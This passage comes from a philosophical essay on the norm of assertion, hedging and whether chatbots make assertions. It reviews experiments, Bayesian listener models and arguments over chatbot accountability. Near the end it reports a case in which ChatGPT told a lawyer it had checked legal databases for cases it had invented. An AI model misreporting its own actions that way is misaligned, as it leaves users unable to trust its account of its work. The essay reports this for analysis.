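| *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, watch | 18.8% | Not asked |
| Kneer, station clock | 65% | 85% |
| Kneer, car | 65% | 90% |
| Kneer, car, three countries | US 80%, Germany 75%, Japan 83% | Not asked |

Graham argues that Turri's experiments can't identify the norm, because "should" can refer either to what a rule requires or to what would achieve someone's goal. A traveller whose train leaves from platform 4 should go to platform 4, but if the departure board sent her to platform 2, she breaks no rule by waiting there. Similarly, Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, so in the second sense she shouldn't say that she has the watch, even if no norm forbids it.

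In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) tested what people meant by "should". According to Graham's account of their figures, 180 of 202 participants said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch. Half of these 180 were then given three possible reasons and could choose more than one. Of these, 91% said that telling her guest this would mean failing in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10% said that it would violate the norms of conversation. The other half were asked whether failing to tell the truth would also break a rule, and 64% said it wouldn't.

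Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the story so that Maria had already answered, which made it too late to advise her on how to reach her goal. In this version, 77.5% of participants either agreed that she should have made her false statement or disagreed that she should not have.

Defenders of factive norms also reply that people confuse breaking a rule blamelessly with not breaking it. Turri and Blouw found this confusion in a study where Doreen drives at 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic's mistake has left her speedometer wrong. About half the participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect, but over 90% said she had broken a rule when they could add that she had done so inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann gave a similar choice to the 155 people who had accepted Maria's statement, and 139 still said she hadn't violated the rules of conversation. With different wording,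 about a quarter of those who called her statement permissible said she had a duty to tell the truth but was excusable. So excuses may explain some of the approval, but probably not most of it.

Turri has answers to some of these criticisms. He reports in his 2017 review that truth was by far the strongest predictor of what people thought a speaker should say, even after controlling for their judgements of whether saying it would be moral, rational, polite or legal. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, he found that removing the sentence about the imperfect inventory made no difference. He seems to be right, because Marsili and Wiegmann also left it out, and 89% of their participants still said that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch. Turri also points out that Reuter and Brössel made several other changes to his story, such as having Maria speak before participants judged her.

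The same paper complicates the idea that justification has nothing to do with truth. When the inventory was right, 98% of participants said that Maria's evidence justified her in *saying* that she had the watch, but only 40% said so when it was wrong. Yet 71% said that the same misleading evidence justified her in *thinking* it. If people generally require more for saying something than for thinking it, that counts against norms that allow speakers to assert whatever they believe.

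The question's wording explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, since most of Kneer's participants approved of false statements even when he asked what the speaker "should" say. Turri says that follow-up studies found a flaw in Kneer's 2018 experiments and supported a factive norm once he removed it. On balance, the evidence suggests that people permit a well-supported statement that turns out to be false, but think it has failed in its purpose. Graham similarly holds that the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones require less. Turri defended a version of this view in 2014 but later abandoned it.

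People are much less tolerant of hunches. In another story, a woman at an airport asks Carlos where the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. In one version he has read this on the departures monitor, and in the other he couldn't find the flight there and is going on a hunch. Kneer found that 93% of American participants accepted the statement when it was based on the monitor. Only 16% accepted it when it was based on a hunch, although 85% agreed that Carlos believed it. In the 2021 study, between 96% and 99% of participants in each country accepted the well-supported statement, but only 12% in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan accepted the one based on a hunch.

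These results count heavily against the belief norm. They are less damaging to Mandelkern and Dorst, who can reply that a hunch about one gate in a large airport doesn't make it likely enough to assert. No participant rated how confident Carlos needed to be. A departures monitor is enough and a hunch isn't, but the experiments provide little guidance on cases in between, such as the colleague's half-remembered sign.

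### A standard that depends on the conversation

Perhaps no single level of evidence is right for all assertions. Sanford Goldberg's *Assertion* (2015) defends a norm whose demands vary with context. Roughly, a speaker must have good enough grounds, and how good they must be depends partly on what the speaker and hearer both take for granted, including what the hearer needs the information for and how good anyone's evidence on the subject is likely to be.

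This would explain why it is acceptable to say without hedging that it will rain tomorrow. Both parties know that a forecast is the best evidence available, and neither expects more. It would also explain why the questioner can infer more from an unhedged "1932" if her colleague knows about the plaque.

Reuter and Brössel make a related suggestion, which they did not test. Patients usually can't assess a doctor's reasons and have to trust what she says, so something close to a knowledge norm may apply to her. Colleagues can question each other, so justified belief may be enough. Reuter and Brössel add that speakers at academic conferences seem to violate the knowledge norm more often than they obey it.

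Some evidence suggests that the stakes don't matter. Turri reports that people gave the same pattern of answers about Maria's watch whether a neighbour asked out of idle curiosity or a federal prosecutor asked as part of an investigation. But that experiment shows only that truth mattered in both cases, not whether people would have expected Maria to do more for the prosecutor, such as open the cabinet and look.

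If Goldberg is right, a hearer needs to know something about the conversation before she can tell how much confidence a plain statement implies. For example, someone who finds "It opened in 1932" in a stranger's notebook doesn't know whether the writer was drafting a guidebook or guessing an answer in a quiz.

### Does the speaker or the sentence claim knowledge?

Graham distinguishes the claim that speakers *may* assert only what they know from the claim that speakers who assert something *represent themselves* as knowing it. The conversational evidence supports the second claim more directly. The second could be true even if the first is false, in which case a plain statement would imply more than the norm requires. Philosophers have offered two main explanations of why speakers would represent themselves as knowing what they plainly state.

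Williamson and Benton think that speakers represent themselves as knowing something by the act of asserting it. Orders require authority, so people who give orders represent themselves as having it. Likewise, if assertion requires knowledge, people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. This explanation depends on the knowledge norm. If assertion requires only justified belief, the same reasoning shows only that speakers represent themselves as having good reasons for what they assert.

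Graham mentions that asserting something might also suggest that the speaker knows it, if the usual point of assertion is to pass on knowledge. Similarly, people who walk into a shop represent themselves as interested in buying something because that is what shops are for, although no rule says they must be interested.

According to Graham's summary of *Representing Knowledge* (2021), van Elswyk holds that a plain declarative sentence contains an unspoken "I know", in the place where a speaker might put "I think" or "I believe". On this view, "Whales are mammals" is "Whales are mammals, I know" with the last two words silent. Those words present the claim to the hearer as something the speaker knows, but whether the sentence is true still depends only on whales.

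Part of the evidence comes from languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. English sentences might do something similar with a silent "I know". This proposal also explains why "Whales are mammals, but I don't know they are" sounds contradictory, since the silent "I know" conflicts with the spoken "I don't know". It also provides a source for the default signal of knowledge that *Hedging in Discourse* describes.

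The proposal has some difficulties. Because the words are silent, the case for them depends on how well they explain what people can hear. They must also be absent from the first half of "If it opened in 1932, it is older than the town hall". Guesses at a pub quiz are also a problem, because they don't seem to claim knowledge. Graham uses the proposal, without endorsing it, to show that plain statements could represent speakers as knowing even if no norm requires them to know what they assert.

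The two explanations give different results when something that isn't an asserter produces a sentence. Suppose a parrot has picked up "It opened in 1932" from a tour guide. The parrot isn't asserting anything, so if the claim to knowledge comes from the act of asserting, the parrot's utterance doesn't carry one, and a visitor who thinks it does has mistaken a noise for an assertion. If the claim comes from the sentence, it is still there, because the parrot has produced the same English sentence as the guide.

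Only van Elswyk's explanation would still work without an asserter, and only in part. In that explanation, the sentence includes a silent "I know", and "I" has to refer to somebody. When the guide says the sentence, "I" refers to her, and visitors can ask how she knows. When the parrot says it, the sentence still has the form of a claim to knowledge, but there may be nobody claiming to know.

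## What a plain statement tells you when the speaker never hedges

How far a reader should trust "It opened in 1932" depends on when its source would have said "I think" instead. If the colleague hedges whenever he has doubts, his plain answer means that he has none. If he never hedges, he might know the date or might have picked it out of the air. Most people are somewhere in between, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much their plain statements reveal:

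P(confidence | plain) ∝ P(plain | confidence) × P(confidence)

The left side is what the reader wants to know, which is how likely the speaker is to have a particular level of confidence, given that he spoke plainly. P(confidence) is the prior, or how often he has that level of confidence about questions of this kind. A reader who makes the competence assumption gives high confidence a high prior. P(plain | confidence) is how often he speaks plainly when he is that confident, and its values across all levels make up his hedging policy. The reader multiplies the prior by P(plain | confidence) at each level, then scales the results so they add up to 1 (∝ means "is proportional to").

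If a speaker never hedges, P(plain | confidence) is 1 at every level of confidence, so a plain statement leaves the reader's prior about his confidence unchanged. A speaker who begins every sentence with "I think" is just as uninformative, because his hedges don't depend on his confidence either.

### Rational Speech Act models

The formula has the same form as Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model of how listeners interpret Laura's report about her letters. Both are Rational Speech Act models. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) introduces the basic version with a speaker who must use one word to identify one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) and says "blue". The listener gives the blue square a 60% chance and the blue circle 40%, because a speaker who meant the circle would more probably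 have said "circle".

The speaker's probabilities of choosing each word correspond to a hedging policy. In the model, they follow from the assumption that speakers prefer words that are informative and easy to say, and a number called α sets the strength of that preference. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) notes that when α is 0, the speaker picks at random among the true things she could say. "Blue" then no longer favours the square over the circle. A chatbot that never hedges doesn't choose its wording at random, but the effect on the reader is similar because the wording no longer depends on what the reader wants to know.

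Scontras and colleagues also point out that a strong prior expectation can outweigh what a listener infers from the wording. If she had good reason to expect the blue circle, she may still favour it after hearing "blue", even though the choice of that word is evidence against it. Likewise, someone with a high opinion of a chatbot may think its answer is well founded, regardless of what she infers from the missing hedge.

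### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A speaker answers questions about local history. Each time, he is either sure, leaning towards an answer, or guessing. He hedges roughly as people do, so he usually speaks plainly when he is sure and rarely does when he is guessing.

| Speaker's confidence | Prior | Chance he is right | Chance he speaks plainly | Prior × chance of speaking plainly |
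|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 95% | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Leaning | 0.3 | 70% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Guessing | 0.2 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.56, so he speaks plainly 56% of the time. Dividing each entry by 0.56 gives the reader's new beliefs after a plain answer: an 80% chance that he is sure, 16% that he is leaning and 4% that he is guessing. If we weight his accuracy at each level by these chances, his plain answers are right 89% of the time. By the same method, his hedged answers are right 61% of the time.

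Suppose a machine has the same knowledge and doubts as the human-like speaker but never hedges. Its answers are right 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 76.5% of the time. The human-like speaker's answers are also right 76.5% of the time overall, but his hedges sort them into a more reliable group and a less reliable one.

Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring what the choice of words adds by subtracting what a listener would believe if she took the words literally from what she believes after reasoning about the speaker. Taken literally, a sentence about a bridge leaves the probability that the speaker is sure at its prior of 0.50. The human-like speaker's plain wording raises that probability to 0.80, so it adds 0.30, while the machine's plain wording adds nothing.

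A reader who assumes the machine hedges like a person will expect its plain answers to be right 89% of the time, which is 12.5 percentage points too high.

### Two sources of overestimation

That reader was wrong only about the hedging policy. Suppose another reader also overestimates the machine, believing it is sure 80% of the time, leaning 15% and guessing 5%. The table shows how often each reader expects a plain answer to be right. The true figure is 76.5%.

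| Reader's prior | Thinks the machine hedges like a person | Knows the machine never hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 89% | 76.5% |
| Too high (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 93% | 88.5% |

When the optimistic reader learns that the machine never hedges, her estimate falls by less than 5 points and is still 12 points too high. Correcting only her prior would be no better, because she would then expect 89%. Either mistake alone pushes her estimate towards 95%, the accuracy of a speaker who is always sure, so correcting only one leaves most of the overestimate.

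Odds make it easier to see that the mistakes are separate. The actual odds that the machine is sure rather than guessing are 2.5 to 1. A human-like speaker is nine times as likely to speak plainly when he is sure as when he is guessing, so a reader who assumes the machine hedges like him multiplies the odds by nine and gets 22.5 to 1. The optimistic reader starts at 16 to 1 and, with the same assumption, ends up at 144 to 1. Once she knows that the machine never hedges, she stops multiplying by nine, but her odds are still 16 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

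Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, split a similar inference in the same way. In their model, a listener decides which of two messages a speaker meant. One term depends on how reliably the speaker's words match his messages, and the other on what a speaker like him was likely to mean. Because the model adds the two terms (they are logarithms of odds), better information about one doesn't correct a mistake in the other. If the words don't match the messages at all, the listener can rely only on her expectations.

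The optimistic reader therefore needs two corrections. To correct her mistake about the policy, someone has to tell her that the machine words guesses and certainties alike, or change how it words them. To correct her prior, she needs a record of how often the machine is right about questions of this kind. That record would also help if she made another mistake about competence and overrated how often the machine is right when it is sure.

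Readers would still need a record even if the machine changed its wording. Under the human-like policy, its plain answers would be right 89% of the time and the optimistic reader would expect 93%, which is only slightly too high. But its hedged answers would be right 61% of the time, and she would expect 73%. She would be right to lower her estimate when she saw a hedge, but her initial estimate would be too high.

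Some evidence from simulations suggests that changing the speaker can help more than changing the listener. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024), simulated listeners identified coloured shapes from messages of one or two words. When the speaker was terse and relied on the listener to fill in the rest, a literal listener was right 80.5% of the time, and one that reasoned about what else the speaker could have said was right 81.2% of the time. With a more explicit speaker, both were right over 85% of the time. The messages were about shapes, so the figures don't carry over to confidence. A reader facing a machine that never hedges is also worse off than these listeners, since reasoning about the machine's choice of words won't reveal its uncertainty.

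### How people learn a speaker's habits

People can learn how a particular speaker uses hedges, sometimes within a few minutes. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020), showed participants short scenes in which a child asks an adult for a blue or an orange gumball. The adult and the participant can see into the gumball machine, but the child can't. The adult says "You'll get a blue one", "You'll probably get a blue one" or "You might get a blue one".

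Each participant watched 20 videos of one speaker. When 60% of the gumballs in a machine were the right colour, a "confident" speaker said "probably" and a "cautious" one said "might". The cautious speaker used "probably" only when 90% were the right colour. Participants then predicted what the same speaker would say about other machines. At 60%, those who had watched the confident speaker rated "probably" as more likely than "might", and those who had watched the cautious speaker did the reverse. The difference remained in a second version with 25 videos, in which both speakers used the two words equally often, so participants had not just noticed which word a speaker used more.

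A further experiment tested how 80 people interpreted what a speaker said. After watching the videos, participants heard the speaker describe a machine they couldn't see, and divided ten coins among nine possible machines to show how likely they thought each one was. They inferred better odds from "might" and "probably" when the cautious speaker said them than when the confident speaker did. Prior beliefs about the machines can't easily explain this, because Schuster and Degen had checked those separately and found that when the speaker's words were unintelligible, people on average thought all the machines equally likely.

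These experiments don't test whether people can learn to discount a plain statement. Both speakers said "You'll get a blue one" only when every gumball was the right colour, so in the experiment a plain statement always deserved full confidence. That matched what people expected beforehand. When Schuster and Degen fitted a model to the expectations of 420 other participants, a speaker needed a chance close to 100% to use the plain form, and usually a somewhat lower one to use "I think". (They mention that this threshold could be read as how certain a speaker must be to assert something plainly, which is what the disputes about the norm of assertion are partly about.)

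But the same paper describes an invented speaker who avoids a strong expression of confidence, the reverse of a chatbot that avoids hedges. He uses "probably" for chances above 75% and could use "almost certainly" above 95%, but strongly dislikes saying the latter. "It will probably snow" would normally suggest a chance between 75% and 95%. A listener who knows the speaker's dislike should allow for any chance from 75% to 100%, because the speaker would say "probably" even if he were almost certain. Similarly, a reader who knows that a chatbot avoids "I think" should no longer take a plain answer to rule out doubt. In the model that best matched participants' behaviour, listeners can learn both what a speaker means by each word and which words he prefers to avoid.

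People can also form separate expectations about different speakers, as listeners did in *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019) after hearing two people use these expressions differently. Some people adapt more than others, and *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* links this variation to how well they update what they are holding in mind.

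The closest parallel to discounting a missing hedge comes from a block-building game. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), people followed instructions from two characters, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. A typical instruction is to stack three green blocks and then build a yellow stack beside them. Most people assume the yellow stack should also have three blocks. That is always right with Pia, but Lisa sometimes leaves out the number when she wants a different one. Participants saw the intended structure after each attempt. They became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, but remained confident about complete instructions from either. They had learned to trust what Lisa said without trusting what she seemed to imply. Someone reading a chatbot that never hedges needs to make the same distinction, by treating "1932" as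 its answer but not treating the missing "I think" as a sign of confidence.

Participants in that game were often visibly let down by Lisa, and other experiments suggest that such experiences affect what listeners infer. Wu and Cai review several studies of how listeners respond to instructions such as "Pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because they assume that the speaker had a reason to say "tall". In a study by Grodner and Sedivy, they stopped doing this when they were told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and he also described things redundantly and misnamed objects. When listeners were not told of an impairment and he was only redundant, they treated him like any other speaker. But in a later study by Gardner and colleagues, the speaker's behaviour alone was enough to stop listeners making the assumption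 when he also left out necessary words and misnamed objects.

Pogue and colleagues likewise found that listeners drew general conclusions about a speaker who left out necessary adjectives, but not about one who used too many. Wu and Cai's explanation is that extra adjectives are common in ordinary speech, so listeners learn little about the individual from them. The same may apply to a chatbot's plain answers. People state facts plainly all the time, so no single unhedged answer seems strange enough to make a reader wonder about the system's policy on hedging.

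### Why chatbot users often can't learn the policy

Participants in the gumball experiments could see the odds while they listened to the speaker. Each video paired the speaker's words with the chance they described, and estimating P(words | confidence) requires such pairs. A chatbot user, such as the woman ordering the plaque, normally sees only the words.

Feedback could partly make up for this, as it did in the block-building game. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer and don't want to look it up. If the date on the plaque is wrong, she may find out months later from a passer-by, or never. And even a careful speaker who was sure would sometimes make a single error like this.

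A user can at least notice that the machine never hedges. In the worked example, the human-like speaker would give 20 plain answers in a row only about once in 100,000 attempts, so such a run is good evidence that the machine differs from that speaker. But it doesn't show how the machine differs, because a speaker who hedged like a person but was always sure would produce the same run about 12% of the time. A user who has seen only plain answers may therefore conclude that the machine is extremely well informed and raise her prior, when she should have changed her view of its hedging policy.

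To tell these explanations apart, she would have to check quite a few answers. Suppose she wants to know whether the machine's plain answers are right 89% of the time or 76.5%. If the lower figure is correct, she would have to check nearly 40 answers, on average, before the evidence favoured it by ten to one. She would also need a fair sample, including answers that seemed obviously right, and the result would apply only to similar questions. If the company replaced the model behind the chatbot, she might have to start again.

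## Whether a chatbot's statement is an assertion

A user who can't learn when her chatbot hedges might hope to hold it answerable for what it says instead. Her colleague asserted that the bridge opened in 1932, so he is answerable for the date, and she can go back to him if it is wrong. If the chatbot also asserts things, she may be entitled to expect similar accountability from it. If it doesn't, its answer is more like the parrot's sentence, and she needs some other reason to think there is any confidence behind it.

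### The case that chatbots assert

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, their answers are meant to inform. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. People worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a false sentence in a story they asked for. That makes sense only if some of its output presents things as fact. Third, chatbots behave much like people who make assertions. If the woman asks for evidence that the bridge opened in 1932, the chatbot will usually offer some, and if she mentions a foundation stone dated 1934, it will probably withdraw its answer.

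This behaviour meets one of the two conditions in Marsili's definition of assertion, that a speaker must defend or retract a claim when challenged. The other condition, that others can hold the speaker accountable, is harder for a chatbot to satisfy.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes an argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. If an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion, they argue, the same announcement by a computer should be one too, because it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. Freiman and Miller also call such output "quasi-testimony", meaning something close to a human witness's testimony. But an airport normally takes responsibility for its announcements, so perhaps the example shows only that the airport is asserting something.

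One obstacle for all these arguments is that assertion seems to require an intention. If ants happened to trace out "It opened in 1932" in the sand, they wouldn't be telling anyone anything. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, replace intentions with objectives, an idea from the philosopher David Armstrong. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, explains that this helps because intending to do something involves believing you can do it, and some kinds of intention seem to involve consciousness. A system could have an objective without that belief or consciousness, so a machine with no inner life might still perform speech acts. But Green and Michel think artificial speakers characteristically act on behalf of their makers, so their account only partly supports the view that a chatbot is a speaker in its own right.

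Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that existing theories of assertion are too tied to human beings, and that a more abstract theory would cover machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop such a theory and show that it was better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither.

### Whether an asserter needs something to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives the most developed argument that current chatbots do not make assertions. It sets two requirements for an asserter. First, the asserter's output must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that its job is to be true or informative. A language model trained only to predict text fails this requirement, but one trained further for correctness may meet it. Second, those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it, and Butlin and Viebahn think current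 systems fail this requirement.

As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctions require that hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's record, and training on human ratings may make the system sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that nothing is bad for a chatbot, because it isn't conscious and doesn't care about anything. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that the complaints had punished it.

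One could reply that losing credibility isn't bad for a two-year-old in any robust sense either, yet she seems to do something close to asserting when she tells her father where she has been. Butlin and Viebahn could accept that she isn't yet a full asserter.

If nothing is bad for a chatbot, it lacks the colleague's selfish motive for hedging, which is to avoid blame. But if developers penalised wrong unhedged answers more heavily than wrong hedged ones during training, the system could learn to hedge when it was likely to be wrong, even though the penalties would never hurt it. So even if Butlin and Viebahn are right about assertion, a missing hedge could still be good evidence of confidence. For that, the system need only be sensitive to criticism in the way the thermometer is.

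The user would still have no one to refer a challenge to. Schlangen (2025), in the keynote talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, draws on Sanford Goldberg's idea that hearers can pass the buck. If a passer-by disputes the date on the plaque, the woman can say that her colleague told her and send the passer-by to him for his reasons. She is entitled to do this because he took on a commitment, and a commitment has consequences for the person who breaks it. A chatbot's answer may convince her just as thoroughly, but Schlangen argues that she would have to answer the challenge herself. Users can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, and its developers can retrain it, but he considers this only a semblance of accountability, and only in aggregate. He also doubts that having the chatbot attribute each claim to a source helps much, because the attribution is as unreliable as the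 claim. That seems too pessimistic when the user can open and read the source.

### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari thinks it is too easy to dismiss the idea that chatbots make assertions by saying that they have no beliefs or intentions. A defender of the idea can call the output "quasi-assertion" instead and still maintain that it passes on knowledge in the same way as human speech. Almotahari grants his opponents this label but argues that chatbot output does not pass on knowledge in that way.

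As Almotahari uses the term, assertion is a way of passing on knowledge through cooperation. The speaker takes proper account of what the hearer is trying to find out and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect and argues that a speaker cannot be cooperative in Grice's sense without it.

Almotahari then argues that chatbots lack discursive respect for their users because users don't seem to owe them any in return. When people work on something together, anyone who benefits from the others' consideration without returning it is free-riding, so a user would owe discursive respect to a chatbot that had it for her. But while she owes a colleague an explanation or an apology if she walks away when he is in mid-sentence, she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab before it finishes replying. Almotahari concludes that chatbots, lacking discursive respect,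 aren't cooperative speakers and therefore don't assert. Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares to the discomfort some players feel about hurting a virtual dog.

This argument depends heavily on the link between respecting someone and deserving their respect. The woman may owe the chatbot nothing simply because nothing she does can harm it. Almotahari agrees that this is plausibly why, but he treats the power to create an obligation as essential to discursive respect. A machine that reliably identified what its user needed and gave her only well-supported statements would therefore still fail his test, even though it would do most of what she wants from a cooperative speaker.

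Almotahari also accepts that a chatbot might pass on knowledge in some other way, as a reliable clock does. People trust a clock because it is usually right, and they don't infer certainty from the fact that it shows the time without a hedge such as "probably".

### Something like a toddler's assertion

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are proto-asserters, meaning that they have some of the features of an asserter, some of them only partially. A toddler is also a proto-asserter. When she is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", she seems to be doing much the same as an older sibling who says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her words, and she has a limited grasp of what other people know. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child who is taking her first steps but can't quite walk yet. They think that chatbots have a different mixture of an asserter's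 features than toddlers do.

Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they pushed the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So the models had something that worked a little like belief and affected what they wrote. The evidence was weaker that language models can reason about other people's minds. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found this ability brittle, though more recent systems may well do better.

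Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, because promising, asserting and betting seem to be all-or-nothing. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because children can gradually acquire the ability to bet even though a person either has bet ten pounds or hasn't.

How a reader should treat a proto-assertion is less clear. A toddler who points at a picture of a rhinoceros and says "dino!" sounds as sure as any adult, but her listeners discount this because they can see she is too young to know much about dinosaurs. A chatbot's prose gives no similar cue. On Williams and Bayne's view, a reader of a chatbot's "It opened in 1932" is entitled to infer confidence only if the chatbot can, as adults can, keep track of how good its grounds are and choose its words accordingly.

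### Make-believe

Fintan Mallory proposes that people who talk to chatbots are taking part in a fiction. Children can treat a cardboard box as a fire engine without believing it could put out a fire. Similarly, Mallory thinks users treat the chatbot as a character who tells them things, and respond as they would if a person had said the same words. This explains how someone can know what a language model is and still find the exchange natural.

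The woman can then say that the fictional character is sure the bridge opened in 1932. But her plaque is real, and a character's certainty normally isn't evidence about the world outside the story. Mallory does think that pretending can teach people something about the prop itself. If so, the character's plain answer might be a clue to the machine's state, but only if that state affects how the character talks.

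Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats a chatbot as different from a calculator only in being a better prop. They think it actually is closer to a real speaker, and doesn't just appear so. Magnus (2025) raises a more practical problem in *On trusting chatbots*. Users could extend the pretence and imagine a knowledgeable, honest character, but that gives them no reason to believe what the chatbot says. He points out that Mallory doesn't claim to say whether people should believe chatbots.

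### Speaking for someone else

Another approach is to identify someone behind the machine as the speaker. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that law or convention can settle who is responsible for a machine's speech by treating the machine as somebody's proxy. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour, and he is responsible for the request she makes at the shop.

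Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue fines for traffic offences. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so a driver who receives a fine knows that it comes from the department. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because probably nobody at the company has ever thought about the bridge, whereas the father knew that his daughter would ask for flour.

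Williams and Bayne report a further problem, raised by Butlin and Viebahn, with treating a chatbot as a proxy. When a proxy just reads out a script, only the person who supplied it asserts anything. A proxy who is free to decide what to say, such as a spokesman, asserts things about what their principal believes. A chatbot has far more freedom than someone reading a script. But if it is like a spokesman, it needs the same abilities as any other asserter, and the appeal to proxy speech was supposed to make those abilities unnecessary.

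The proxy account can identify who is answerable to the woman for "It opened in 1932", but it doesn't identify anyone who is confident of the date. Even if the company is answerable, no employee is sure of it. At most, the company is confident that its product is usually right about this sort of thing, and it would be just as confident if the chatbot had given a different year.

The account works best when the user is the principal. If the woman copies the date onto the plaque, she or her employer is asserting it. Readers will reasonably suppose that somebody checked the date, and they will infer confidence from the plain statement even though there may never have been any.

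### Who is answerable if the date is wrong

The positions imply quite different advice for the woman with the plaque. The entries on confidence below are mostly inferences, because the arguments for these positions concern assertion in general rather than missing hedges.

| Position | What entitles her to infer confidence | Who is answerable to her |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots assert | The norm of assertion, whatever it is, if the chatbot generally follows it | The chatbot, which must defend or withdraw the date |
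| They don't, because nobody can sanction them | Only evidence that the system's wording varies with its confidence | Nobody, as a speaker |
| They proto-assert | The same evidence, plus whatever partial grasp of the norm the system has | The chatbot in a weak sense, and mainly whoever supervises it |
| Users make believe | Nothing outside the fiction, unless the fiction is a good guide to the machine | Nobody inside the fiction can be |
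| A company or user asserts through them | That party's own confidence, if it has any | That party |
| Their output is not cooperative speech | Nothing in the act of speaking, though a good record can support belief in the date | Nobody, as a speaker |

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that many chatbot statements leave a responsibility gap. Such a gap exists when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable candidate. In an early example by Andreas Matthias, a lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned to do.

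Löhr thinks the gap is clearer with speech, because speakers have obligations to particular people. If a man tells his neighbour that the bank is open on Sundays, he is answerable to her for the truth of what he said. If it isn't true, she can demand an explanation, but a stranger in another town normally can't.

Löhr's main example is an imaginary home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because the assistant was only passing on her order. But if it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which said openly that the device would make mistakes while it learned. No engineer controlled that particular sentence, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of owing her anything either.

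He concludes that we must either broaden the idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't speak at all, which he thinks would leave us with no words for what they do. But it isn't clear what holding a chatbot responsible would achieve. It can produce an apology, but like the thermometer recalibrating itself, it loses nothing by doing so. Accepting that chatbots don't speak is also less drastic than he suggests, since people already talk about what a clock or a road sign says without holding it responsible.

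Löhr's case against blaming the company relies on a machine that keeps changing in its owner's hands. The model behind a chatbot usually stays the same until the company updates it. And although the company can't foresee that the chatbot will get this bridge wrong, it can foresee that some proportion of its plain answers will be wrong, and it has a good deal of influence over how often they contain hedges. Compare a publisher who knows that a fifth of the dates in a guidebook are guesses and prints them all in the same way. Readers could fairly blame the publisher for that decision, even if nobody there had an opinion about any particular bridge. (Legal liability is a separate matter, which courts have begun to consider.)

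So there may be a gap for each answer but not for the hedging policy. Löhr is still right that the woman has lost something. Her colleague owed her the correct date, or at least a warning that he was guessing. The company's duty is to its users in general, and it could fulfil that duty and still leave her with the wrong date.

### Taking a chatbot at its word

A reader can believe a source that asserts nothing. Magnus gives the example of an online shop that lists a product as out of stock. He believes the listing, although no person has told him that the product is out of stock, but he wouldn't be shocked to find that the listing was wrong. He asks whether people can trust chatbots even to that extent.

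Trusting a person's word normally means assuming that she is competent and sincere. Magnus argues that neither assumption makes sense for a chatbot, because it doesn't have beliefs in the usual sense. Sincerity requires that what someone says could differ from what she believes. Readers therefore have to judge a chatbot's claims as they would those from an unknown website, and he thinks two of their usual methods fail.

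One way to assess a statement is to consider whether its source is an authority. Magnus says that a chatbot can't be one because it only has a model of discourse, with no independent connection to the things that people talk about. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Many chatbots can now look things up, so that example is out of date. His more general claim that chatbots only model discourse is also doubtful. He discusses a model that developed an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained only on records of games, but he regards this as a special case. Experiments by Marks and Tegmark suggest that models trained on ordinary text also represent something about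 whether statements are true.

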